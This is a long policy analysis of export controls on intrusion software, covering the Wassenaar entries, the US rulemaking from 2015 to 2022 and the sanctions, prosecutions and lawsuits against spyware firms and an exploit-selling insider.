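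The vendor would still need a licence for the control software even if it replaced a special server with an ordinary one from a shop. The retail exemption doesn't help a company that sells only to police and intelligence agencies. Training the customer's officers can also require a licence, although the exemptions cover the minimum information necessary to run a product whose export a government has already approved.

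A commercial penetration-testing framework lets a tester choose an exploit, attach the instructions it should carry, send it to a client's computer and control that computer afterwards. The framework generates, delivers and communicates with intrusion software, so 4.D.4 covers it almost as clearly as it covers the spyware vendor's software. The client's permission does not change this. The American Commerce Department read the entries the same way in its draft rule (Federal Register, 2015), which said they included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses.

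The exemptions can leave more careful sellers with more paperwork. A free, open-source framework needs no licence, even if criminals download it. A paid one needs no licence if anyone can buy it from a website and install it without help. But a company that vets its buyers, or gives them a lot of help, may lose the exemption because it no longer sells "without restriction". Cross also complained that under the British guidance a multinational company needed a licence to send such a tool between its own offices unless it was a mass-market product.

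*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security…* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) describes tools that write exploits automatically. Such a tool examines a program and searches for a sequence of steps that would let an attacker take control. If it finds one, it produces an exploit, which proves that the flaw is dangerous. Software companies have more bugs than they can fix at once, so they can use these exploits to decide which to fix first.

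The tool's purpose is to generate exploits, and 4.D.4 covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software, so a lawyer would struggle to argue that the tool is not covered. A university group that puts its tool online for anyone to use is exempt, but Bratus and colleagues point out that such prototypes usually pass to start-ups, which have the engineers to make them work on large commercial programs. A start-up that sells the improved version only to selected customers needs a licence. The controls would then apply just as the tool became useful to most defenders.

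Some servers have to run continuously, so their operators use programs that patch software while it is running. A patching program searches the server's memory for the faulty code, which address space layout randomization (ASLR) has put in an unpredictable place, and diverts the running software to a corrected version. This clearly changes the execution path to run instructions from outside. It is less clear whether it also "defeats" ASLR. Bratus and colleagues say it does, because it reveals the location ASLR was hiding. A government could reply that ASLR exists to stop intruders, and that an administrator who looks up an address on her own machine hasn't defeated it.

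If Bratus and colleagues are right, the patch becomes intrusion software. The patch itself could still be exported freely, but the system that generates or delivers it would fall under 4.A.5 or 4.D.4. The original text had no exception for updates that the machine's owner had authorised. The members added one in 2017, so they evidently thought the concern was worth addressing.

### How well the critics read the text

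*Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (Dullien, 2015) is the best-known case against the agreement. Thomas Dullien, a security researcher living in Switzerland, routinely shared code with colleagues abroad and occasionally carried working exploits across borders. He thought the agreement had made this a crime without a licence. He quoted the definition of intrusion software as the most damaging passage, and wrote as though everything that met it needed an export licence.

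The definition of "intrusion software" controls nothing without the entries that use it. Access Now, a digital-rights group, made this point in a 2015 technical review that compared the entries with documentation of existing products. The review found both entries narrowly tailored and blamed much of the confusion over what is controlled on the distance between the definition and the entries.

Dullien pointed to the wrong passage, but he was largely right that private cooperation across borders had become legally risky. Besides exchanging finished exploits, researchers who work together discuss how an exploit works and why it sometimes fails, and 4.E.1.c covers much of that discussion if they keep it private. It may also cover an exploit's source code, because the Wassenaar members agreed that each country could treat source code on the list as software alone or as both software and technology.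 A government that takes the second view could argue that exploit code is itself technology for developing intrusion software.

He also feared that researchers analyzing malware could no longer send foreign colleagues the attack tools they found on hacked computers. The drafters had protected samples of the malware itself, but not the software that builds or controls it, which investigators sometimes find too. An analyst would have to separate the two before sending anything. Just Security doubted that a clear line existed, since the code that installs a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, could count as part of the rootkit or as a separate tool for delivering it.

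Dullien's larger argument was that export controls give governments power over researchers. He imagined a researcher, Bob, who reports browser flaws to an American company. The intelligence service in Bob's country wants exploits, and tells him that he has been breaking export law. It offers to approve his future reports if he waits three months, during which the service can use the flaws. Bob would then find it easier to sell flaws to his own government than to report them abroad, and the browser's users would stay exposed for longer.

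The Wassenaar text contains no instruction to do this, and Dullien gave no real example. But American officials had used encryption licensing in a somewhat similar way, offering easier exports to companies that would build in key recovery. Uncertainty about the rules can also discourage researchers before any official acts. In July 2015 a British researcher left details of his exploits out of an academic paper because he feared breaking the new rules, iTnews reported. Publishing the details would probably have put them outside the controls, so his mistake suggests that the rules were hard to follow.

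Bratus and colleagues read the text more carefully than Dullien did. They understood that it controlled the tools around malware but not malware itself, and argued that this was the wrong way round for research. In their view, researchers now advance mainly by turning manual work into tools that other people can use. Their example is return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together scraps of code already in the target instead of introducing new code. Early defences did not account for a program that could find the scraps automatically. Researchers built compilers that did this, which gave defenders a realistic test. Under the 2013 text, exporting such a compiler requires a licence unless an exemption applies, but exporting one of the exploits it produces generally doesn't.

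This objection follows from the word "generation", and even groups that wanted controls on spyware accepted part of it. EFF (2015) and other rights organisations asked the American government to ease the controls on development tools that the word would cover.

Some of their other examples read the definition too broadly. They cite browser add-ons, which change how a browser runs, as evidence that "standard execution path" makes no sense in modern software. The phrase is vague, but an ordinary add-on doesn't meet the first condition because it doesn't evade or defeat any protection. They also say the definition clearly covers Detours, a Microsoft library for redirecting functions in running Windows programs. Malware authors do use Detours, but so do people who monitor and repair software. A general-purpose library isn't obviously "specially designed" for intrusion, although a cautious company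 lawyer might not rely on that argument.

Fuzzers look for flaws by making programs crash. A fuzzer that stops at the crash is probably free of the controls, because a crash doesn't run anyone's instructions, and 4.D.4 covers software that generates intrusion software, not every program that helps somebody write it. Bratus and colleagues believe the entries do cover fuzzers, because finding a crash is a step towards an exploit. A fuzzer that goes on to produce a working exploit is controlled, and a company with thousands of crashes to sort needs that kind.

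Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send out data without informed permission. Spyware has to do this to be useful, whereas a debugger or a patching program doesn't. Their definition also takes account of the owner's consent, which is the main difference between a penetration tester and a spy.

However, it would control exfiltration software directly, so antivirus companies would again need licences to exchange spyware samples, which the drafters had tried to avoid. It would not cover a zero-day exploit that only allows someone else's spyware to be installed. Licensing officers would also find consent difficult to judge, because they see a product before anyone has used it. A spyware vendor could design its product to ask an administrator for permission, then sell it to a government that knows how to turn the request off.

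## The American draft rule of 2015 and the rewritten text, 2015 to 2022

The United States agreed to the intrusion-software entries in December 2013 but took more than eight years to put them into its own law. The Commerce Department normally adopts a Wassenaar change by publishing a final rule without asking for comments, but its officials grew worried while drafting this one. Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary in charge, told Congress in written testimony that the entry on technology for developing intrusion software could badly damage American cyber defence, including the government's own. In May 2015 the department therefore published the entries as a proposal and invited comments, which Wolf called an "unprecedented step".

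### What the draft would have required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export the controlled items anywhere except Canada. Almost none of the usual licence exceptions would have applied, apart from one for exports to or on behalf of the American government. The draft copied the Wassenaar definition and entries nearly word for word, but the bureau added other conditions.

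Most importantly, the draft withdrew Wassenaar's mass-market exemption (for software on open sale) from cybersecurity software, as American rules already did for some encryption. An American company would have needed a licence to export a penetration-testing program that a competitor in another member country could sell freely.

The bureau also explained that controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The Wassenaar entry arguably covered such research already, but few researchers had noticed before the bureau's explanation.

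Officials would have looked favourably on exports to most foreign offices of American companies, to trusted business partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They would have judged other applications case by case, taking human rights into account. But by default they would have refused a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". Applicants would have had to declare such functions or explain how their product ruled them out, and the bureau could have demanded the relevant source code.

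The draft did not define "rootkit" or "zero-day". A penetration-testing framework that lets users load their own exploits could be said to support zero-days even if its maker supplies none, so a strict official could have refused a licence for nearly every such product. The bureau expected to issue broad licences for certain customers and countries, which would have softened the effect, but companies had only that statement to rely on.

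The zero-day policy also seemed to contradict the entries' drafters, who had told Privacy International that exploits themselves would need no licence. Wolf, however, told Congress that the intended targets included the French exploit seller VUPEN, as well as Hacking Team and FinFisher, so the governments that had agreed on the text evidently did not all see its purpose the same way.

### The comments

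By July the bureau had received 264 comments, nearly all negative. According to Wolf's summary, quoted in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016), some commenters thought no government could apply the Wassenaar entries without seriously harming cybersecurity, while others suggested exceptions and clearer definitions. Some supported the aim. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, warned in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for research.

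Google called the rules dangerously broad and vague (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*). Google was worried about bug bounties, programmes in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its products. The company and the finder often need to discuss how an exploit works, and if they are in different countries, what either one tells the other about it can be an export.

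Other companies described their difficulties at a House hearing in January 2016. The transcript, the House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2016), includes an example from Iain Mulholland, the senior security engineer at VMware, an American software company. A researcher in Poland who worked for a Dutch firm had found a flaw in VMware's products. VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the patch were in India. Several of the employees in America were foreigners. Mulholland counted four licences for messages between countries and several more for conversations between employees at neighbouring desks.

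His count wrongly included Canada, which the draft exempted, and left out India. The United States also had no control over exports from Poland, where the European Union's version of the entries already applied. But he was right about the desks, because telling a foreign colleague how to exploit the flaw would have been a deemed export.

Microsoft received more than 1,000 reports of flaws a year, and its lawyer Cristin Goodwin estimated that each might need three to five licences. This was a worst case, since one broad licence could have covered many reports. Symantec, an antivirus company, held fewer than a dozen licences and expected to need at least 1,000 more. Its applications took six months on average to prepare. It would also have needed a licence to discuss much of its research with an American employee at one of its foreign offices.

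Licensing delays mattered most during an attack. Goodwin described a German infrastructure company that suspects an intruder is stealing its data and calls in an American security firm. The investigators need tools that can watch the intruder without alerting him. If they have to wait weeks for a licence to bring those tools to Germany, he can keep stealing data.

### The hearing and the failed renegotiation

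Commerce had already shelved the draft by then, and Wolf promised that the next step would not be a final rule. Members of Congress from both parties still attacked the draft, and about 125 had signed a letter to the president's national security adviser the month before.

Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation at Wassenaar, said the negotiators thought they were controlling only purpose-built suites that let an operator secretly take data from a system or send it commands, and the industry's reaction had surprised them. Commerce had shown the original idea to its industry advisers, who did not object. Symantec's Cheri McGuire replied that, as far as she knew, the advisory committees had included nobody from the cybersecurity industry and had seen different wording from the text Wassenaar adopted. Wolf said the committees did have some cybersecurity expertise at the time, and had more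 now.

Mulholland held up the 40 lines of code for exploiting Heartbleed and said that export controls could not contain something anyone could photocopy. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department pointed out that governments also control dangerous pathogens, some of which people can dig up in their own gardens, and that these controls have proved useful. That is a fair answer to the claim that controls are pointless for anything easy to copy, but it doesn't address the companies' main complaint, which was about speed.

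The companies wanted to change the Wassenaar text itself. A less strict American rule would have made it easier for VMware's engineers to talk to each other, but it could not have lifted Poland's export restrictions on a researcher there who wanted to write to them.

On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States had proposed removing the controls on technology for developing intrusion software, and would also discuss the remaining controls on tools for commanding and delivering it. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2016) quotes her warning that nobody could predict the outcome, because all 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had to approve any change.

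By January 2016, 31 members had applied the entries, and Van Diepen expected them to ask why the Americans were having problems when they had none. The talks failed that December, although the American delegation had brought technical experts. Lawmakers from both parties urged the new Trump administration to try again, and in December 2017 the members agreed on narrower wording. Hinck reports that Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advised the delegation, welcomed the changes as fixes for the industry's complaints.

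### The 2013 and 2017 texts compared

| Part of the list | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and equipment (4.A.5) | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
| Software (4.D.4) | For the same four purposes | For the three new purposes, but not basic updates that the machine's owner or administrator has authorised |
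| Technology (4.E.1.c) | For developing intrusion software | The same, but not for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response |
| Definition of intrusion software | Evades or defeats protections, then takes or changes data or redirects a program | Unchanged |

The new phrase "command and control" describes a spyware vendor's server well. It should exclude a program that runs malware in isolation so that an analyst can study it. The old words "operation" and "communication" might have covered such a program. But a penetration-testing framework also commands the software it plants, so it generally remains on the list. So does a tool that writes exploits automatically, because the negotiators kept the word "generation", which researchers had objected to.

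The exemptions for disclosure and incident response helped researchers more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) gives the agreed definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, for the purpose of resolving it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

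The Boston researcher in the earlier example can therefore write to the mail program's engineers in Munich and explain how she got past its protections. The exemption applies even if they pay her, so it also covers an ordinary bug bounty report. It doesn't cover a private explanation to an exploit broker that plans to keep the flaw secret, because the broker isn't responsible for fixing it. Under these definitions, sending the same file can be exempt or not depending on who receives it and why.

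The exemptions have two important limits. First, they apply to technology, meaning information and know-how, but not to the software and equipment in the other entries. The American investigators in Germany could share everything they knew about the attack, but might still need permission to bring a controlled tool. Second, the definitions assume a particular flaw or incident. Two researchers who privately compare ways of defeating a phone's defences, without a flaw to report, may not be exempt.

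Commenters raised this second problem in 2021 and asked the bureau to exempt routine sharing of exploits for security purposes. The bureau declined in the Federal Register (2022), replying that much of what worried them, such as describing attackers' techniques or identifying products with flaws, needed no licence anyway. The definition of intrusion software had not changed, however, and Ruohonen and Kimppa thought that whether an exploit was exempt still depended on interpretation and circumstances.

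### License Exception ACE

Commerce issued its new rule on 21 October 2021, nearly four years after the Wassenaar agreement. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after a 45-day delay to prepare more guidance. It omitted the draft's presumption against licensing zero-day and rootkit products and its ban on using the mass-market exemption.

The rule added the 2017 entries to the control list and created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies export the listed items to most of the world without applying for a licence. The table shows how the exception works under the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, as in force in August 2026.

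| Recipient | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran or North Korea | Yes |
| A government body in a country of concern, a group that includes China but also Israel and Taiwan | Yes, with narrow exceptions for Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus |
| A private company or person in China, Russia or another country that raises national security concerns or is under an arms embargo | Yes, except for certain recipients and for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
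| A government body or private customer elsewhere, such as in Germany or Japan | No |
| Anyone, if the exporter has reason to know that the item will be used on a system without its owner's or operator's permission | Yes |

The favoured recipients in the third row are banks and other financial firms, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies. For example, an American firm can send a penetration-testing tool to a private bank in Shanghai without a licence, but would need one to send it to a software company there. This exemption does not cover equipment for monitoring a whole country's internet traffic. The row does not apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer working privately in California can usually see the tool's source code, but one working there for the Chinese government can't.

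In Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus, the national teams that respond to computer attacks can receive controlled tools to deal with an incident or fix a flaw. Police and courts there can receive "digital artifacts", meaning traces an attack leaves on a computer, if investigating an attack on one of the favoured kinds of organisation.

The last row matters most for spyware. Police who secretly install spyware on a suspect's phone don't have the owner's permission, so an American vendor can't use ACE to sell it to them, even in Germany. The vendor could use ACE to sell a testing tool to a German company that wants to attack its own network. Bratus and colleagues had wanted the law to take account of consent, and ACE does so without requiring officials to infer consent from the software's design. The condition still depends on what the exporter knows, or should have known, about the customer's plans.

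In May 2022 the bureau added the same condition to the licence exception for encryption, where it applies to tools for breaking encryption and testing networks. Without this change, a vendor could have added encryption to a controlled hacking tool and exported it under the encryption rules.

Several people complained that "government end user" was too vague, so the bureau added a list. It includes state research institutes, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and telephone companies, airlines and other firms in certain industries if a government controls at least 25% of their voting shares. One commenter warned that companies would have to check whether foreign bug hunters had government ties before talking to them, which would discourage such work. The bureau acknowledged that companies would sometimes have to check, but considered this necessary to keep controlled items from hostile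 governments.

This burden is smaller than it looks, because the technology entries exempt information exchanged to fix a flaw, no matter who receives it. A company can discuss a repair with a researcher who works for the Chinese government without a licence under those entries, but it may need one to send that researcher a controlled tool.

The law firm DLA Piper, in its *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), called ACE "highly fact-specific" and thought it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. But the bureau expected companies to file just 170 new licence applications a year, while 1,010 shipments under the new entries would qualify for ACE. It based 120 of the applications on shipments recorded in 2020 under older entries that the rule amended. It had no trade data for the new entries, so it estimated the other 50 applications and the 1,010 shipments by applying small percentages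 to total exports of technology services. It put the yearly cost of the paperwork at $2,520, based on 29.6 minutes for each application at $30 an hour. That figure excludes the time lawyers spend deciding whether to apply, which is probably the larger expense. One commenter called the estimate far too low, but nobody offered a better one.

### Did the rules discourage research?

Most of the 2015 comments predicted what the rule would do, but it never took effect. The evidence of actual harm comes from countries that had already applied the 2013 text, and from companies that were unsure what the text meant. At the hearing, McGuire said Symantec was holding back a product it had released in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do. She said other American companies were withdrawing from international research because their lawyers considered it too risky.

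Mulholland mentioned an unnamed company that had pulled out of a long-running security conference in Japan. This was almost certainly Hewlett-Packard, which in 2015 withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a Tokyo contest in which researchers break into phones for prizes. Contestants explain their exploits to the sponsor so that it can report the flaws to the phones' makers, and sending such an explanation out of Japan could have been a controlled export. No American rule was in force, so the company must have been worried about the law in Japan or elsewhere.

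These cases and that of the British researcher who cut details from his paper show that the 2013 text changed some people's behaviour, but not how often. Symantec and VMware were lobbying against the controls, although their witnesses testified under oath.

Van Diepen, who supported the controls, replied that most other members had applied the text for over a year "without apparent controversy". He argued that the problems the companies described were not specific to the United States, so firms elsewhere should have had them too. Governments had considerable freedom in how they applied the entries, and he thought the other members had used it.

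The critics answered that the other members had much less to lose. Goodwin said 81% of the world's security companies were American, and Representative Will Hurd told Van Diepen that none of the 31 countries had a comparable industry. This difference in size explains why the other governments heard fewer complaints, but not why American companies, which dealt with researchers in those countries every day, could give only a few examples of harm.

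VMware's figures also suggest that the harm was limited. More than half of the flaws reported to it in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, and Mulholland thought that most of those reports would have required a licence. The figure may include Americans, who needed no licence, and he gave no earlier figure for comparison. Still, he had warned that small research firms would stop reporting flaws if they had to apply for licences, and many in countries with the controls were evidently still reporting them. Perhaps they had never heard of the rules, or their governments read the text more narrowly than he did. Either would have prevented most of the damage, but researchers would have been relying on officials not to enforce the text as written.

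The bureau received 12 comments on the 2021 rule, compared with 264 in 2015. Several commenters still found the rule complicated. The shorter comment period may have reduced the number of comments a little, but the companies that had predicted thousands of licence applications had mostly got what they asked for, and a researcher reporting a flaw no longer had to rely on a lenient reading of the law.

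## Licences, sanctions and prosecutions against spyware firms and exploit brokers, 2012 to 2026

Governments wrote the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software with a few companies in mind. Two of them, Hacking Team in Milan and FinFisher in Munich, were based in the European Union, which began applying the entries at the end of 2014. Their history is the best test of whether a licence requirement restrains a spyware seller. Governments later also tried blacklists, financial sanctions and criminal charges, and WhatsApp filed a lawsuit.

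### Licences in Italy and Germany

The first licence requirement for spyware came from the encryption rules. In August 2012 the British government told Privacy International that Gamma, which then sold FinFisher, needed a licence to export the spyware outside the EU because it used controlled encryption. A vendor could have avoided this requirement by leaving out the encryption.

Italy briefly stopped Hacking Team's exports in autumn 2014, citing human rights. The company's leaked emails show that it lobbied officials and its contacts in the security services, and Italy soon let the exports resume. In 2015 Italy gave the company a global licence, which let it sell to customers in dozens of countries without applying for each sale. Italy revoked this licence in March 2016, after the leak had exposed the company's customers and a few weeks after the murder of Giulio Regeni, an Italian student,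 in Egypt. Hacking Team then needed a separate licence for every sale outside the EU, but it could still sell freely within the EU.

The revocation hurt a company that was already in trouble. The 2015 leak had made its source code available to anyone, including antivirus firms, and several customers had left, so it is hard to say how much of the later decline the revocation caused. The ministry had known roughly what the company sold, and to whom, when it granted the global licence.

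Germany was stricter, and its government said it had approved no exports of intrusion software since the EU rules took effect. Yet in 2017 researchers found FinFisher's spyware on a fake website aimed at supporters of a Turkish opposition march. Four German organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, arguing that the spyware was too new to have been exported before licences were required. Police searched the company's offices and related premises in October 2020, and prosecutors took action against its bank accounts. The company closed in early 2022 after filing for insolvency.

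In May 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers with exporting without a licence, alleging that they had used a Bulgarian company to conceal a sale worth about €5 million to Turkish intelligence. The licence requirement apparently did not prevent the sale, but it made unlicensed exporting a crime that prosecutors could investigate. They relied on outsiders to find the evidence because customs officers could not have seen the software leave the country.

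### The EU regulation and Israel's licences

The EU's 2021 export regulation kept the Wassenaar entries and added an end-use control for "cyber-surveillance items", meaning dual-use products specially designed for secretly monitoring people through their data. Unlisted products of this kind now need a licence if the authorities tell the exporter that a customer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a purpose through its own checks must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

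This fixes a weakness of the 2013 entries, which include nothing about the customer. But national governments still decide whether to grant licences. In November 2021, two months after the regulation took effect, Greece licensed Athens-based Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. The Greek government acknowledged this to *The New York Times* a year later. Madagascar's poor human rights record gave Greece good grounds to refuse under the regulation. The Greek intelligence service was itself involved in a scandal over Predator, and probably did not want Intellexa to fail.

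Israel's Defence Ministry licenses the marketing and export of spyware under a 2007 law. NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware can take over a phone without the owner touching anything, needed the ministry's approval for each customer. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that Israel had used these approvals to win diplomatic support, and that it had renewed Saudi Arabia's access after the crown prince appealed to Israel's prime minister. Israel also refused to let Ukraine buy Pegasus, apparently to avoid angering Russia.

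The Israeli system could therefore stop sales, and did, but officials had priorities other than protecting the people whose phones customers were reading. After the United States blacklisted NSO in November 2021, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell intrusion tools from 102 to 37. Foreign pressure seems to have limited sales more than the previous fourteen years of Israel's licensing law had.

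### The Entity List and the 2023 order

The Commerce Department added NSO and a smaller Israeli rival, Candiru, to the Entity List in November 2021. It said both had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists, officials and embassy workers. Since then, American companies have needed a licence to send either firm anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and the department's default is to refuse.

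This damaged NSO, which relied on American computers and software and had large debts. Within weeks the credit agency Moody's warned that it might default. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris negotiated to buy NSO's technology, but dropped the plan after the White House objected. But NSO survived, and in June 2026 WhatsApp (2026) still described it as a blacklisted firm.

An Entity List entry restricts what Americans may send to a company, but it does not stop the company from selling spyware or American agencies from buying it. Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the government or a significant risk that foreign governments will misuse it. Agencies can still use commercial spyware that poses neither risk.

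The order worked through the government's own purchasing, so vendors could not avoid it by moving abroad. President Trump did not revoke it in 2025, but his administration applied it more leniently. In August 2025 the immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel. Officials had suspended the contract in 2024 to check whether it complied with the order.

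### Intellexa's sanctions and the Greek convictions

Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, founded Intellexa and ran it through companies in several countries. The Commerce Department put Intellexa on the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury went further and sanctioned Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and five companies. These sanctions freeze their American assets and prohibit Americans from doing business with them. Foreign banks often refuse sanctioned customers too.

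Sales of Predator continued anyway, as the Treasury said that September when it sanctioned five more people and a British Virgin Islands company. ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions* reports that the company had allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* reports that researchers had found signs of likely new customers in countries including Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Predator use appeared to have slowed by 2025, though customers were still using it in Iraq and probably Pakistan. The slowdown may be partly an illusion, because Intellexa had changed how it named its internet domains, which made its servers harder to find.

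On 30 December 2025, the Treasury removed three of the sanctioned people from its list: Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. Its press release gave no reason (The Hacker News, *U.S. Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Three*, 2025). The Treasury told Reuters reporter Raphael Satter that the three had petitioned for reconsideration and had each "demonstrated measures to separate themselves" from Intellexa. A way off the list is useful because sanctions are supposed to make people leave such firms. But the Treasury published no evidence that the three had left, and Access Now asked to see the evidence.

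Less than two months later, a court in Athens convicted Hamou, Dilian, the Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, whose security firm had bought Predator, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026). The offences dated from 2020 and 2021, so the verdict does not contradict the Treasury's claim that Hamou had since left. The court sentenced each defendant to more than 126 years. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) reports that they could serve at most eight years because the charges were misdemeanours, and that the court suspended the sentences pending appeal.

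Dilian called his conviction unfounded and said that governments, his only customers, were responsible for how they used the technology. None of the four people convicted was a Greek official. The Greek court did not need an export law because it was punishing the use of spyware against people in Greece. The appeal hearing is set for December 2026. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that eight people whose phones had traces of Predator are also suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, and that the case is due in court next April.

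### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 users. It claimed that NSO had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main American anti-hacking law), a similar California law and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. The courts rejected this argument, and in late 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO was liable.

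In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. Judge Hamilton found the punitive damages excessive (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*) and limited them to nine times the compensation, which made the total $4,447,190. According to CyberScoop's *WhatsApp wins injunction against NSO Group, spyware damages reduced*, she reasoned that courts had seen too few cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious".

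The more serious part of the ruling was a permanent injunction forbidding NSO to target WhatsApp or its users. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp* reports that NSO had warned the injunction could "force NSO out of business". In December 2025 the judge refused to suspend it during the appeal, partly because she thought NSO was unlikely to win, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025).

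NSO is challenging the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages in the Ninth Circuit (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026). Several civil society groups filed a joint brief supporting WhatsApp (Access Now, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). In June 2026 WhatsApp asked for a contempt ruling, saying that NSO had continued to target WhatsApp users. If that is right, NSO was still operating and violating the injunction almost eight months after Hamilton issued it.

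The lawsuit still produced evidence and testimony about how NSO worked, which licensing had not. WhatsApp didn't need Israel's cooperation or an American official's approval to bring it. But the case took six years to reach a judgment, and few victims of spyware have legal resources like Meta's.

### New names and new owners

Spyware firms have survived these measures partly by changing their names, owners or countries. Candiru had five official names between 2014 and 2020, according to Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware. In 2025 an American investment fund reportedly bought Candiru's business for about $30 million and transferred it to a new company that was not on the Entity List. Dilian moved his operations from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police seized a surveillance van he had shown to a journalist.

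Hacking Team's business continued after the leak and Italy's licensing decision, and the company became Memento Labs under a new owner in 2019. Researchers have linked Memento's spyware to attacks on media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia and Belarus (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

NSO kept its name, but American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds took control of it in 2025. David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, became its chairman. The Entity List did not prevent the purchase, because it restricts exports to a company rather than investment in it. The new owners may make NSO more careful about its customers, and they also have better access than the previous owners to the officials who could take it off the list.

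A company that moves or changes owners still has to find new banks, reassure customers and keep engineers who may not want to work for a sanctioned firm. FinFisher's closure shows that these problems can put a company out of business when prosecutors reach its money, but most of the others moved or found new owners.

### The Pall Mall Process

Sellers can choose among countries, so in February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks to bring countries together on commercial hacking tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, 25 countries signed the first agreement, along with Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta.

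In April 2025 more than twenty governments endorsed a code of practice for states. They agreed to use hacking tools lawfully and under independent oversight, to consider export controls and sanctions against irresponsible vendors, and to take a vendor's conduct into account when buying. The code covers exploit brokers as well as spyware firms and, unlike the Wassenaar entries, addresses governments as customers.

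The code is voluntary, however, and nobody checks compliance. Greece endorsed it, but Israel did not. It is probably most useful as an agreed standard that officials and campaigners can cite when a government buys from a firm with a bad record.

### The theft from Trenchant

Exploit brokers attracted less attention than spyware firms until an insider sold one of them an American contractor's best exploits. The insider, Peter Williams, was an Australian who had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the equivalent of the NSA. He then joined a company that became part of Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris that writes exploits for the United States and its closest allies.

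In April 2022 Williams created an email account under the name "John Taylor" and contacted Operation Zero, a St Petersburg broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, he then copied code from Trenchant's secure network, which had no internet connection, onto a portable drive. He moved the code to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it encrypted to the broker.

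Williams sold eight exploit components over three years, each under a written contract. The first brought him about $240,000, and another was to pay $2 million. The broker generally paid part of the price after confirming that the code worked and the rest if it kept working, much as Hacking Team had paid its suppliers. Williams also agreed in one case to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. He was due more than $4 million under the contracts and received about $1.3 million, in cryptocurrency. His job at Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period, according to Zero Day.

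In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It had him oversee the investigation, which found no break-in and discovered only that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated machine to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended another employee, whom the company suspected of leaking exploits and later fired. The man denied leaking them, and prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame.

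By then Williams knew he had lost control of the code, because he had discovered that a South Korean broker was using some he had written and sold to the Russians. In June 2025 he agreed to sell another component for $500,000, although he knew the FBI was investigating. A few weeks later he told agents how a thief might have got the code out, describing the method he had used himself. In August they confronted him with the evidence and he confessed.

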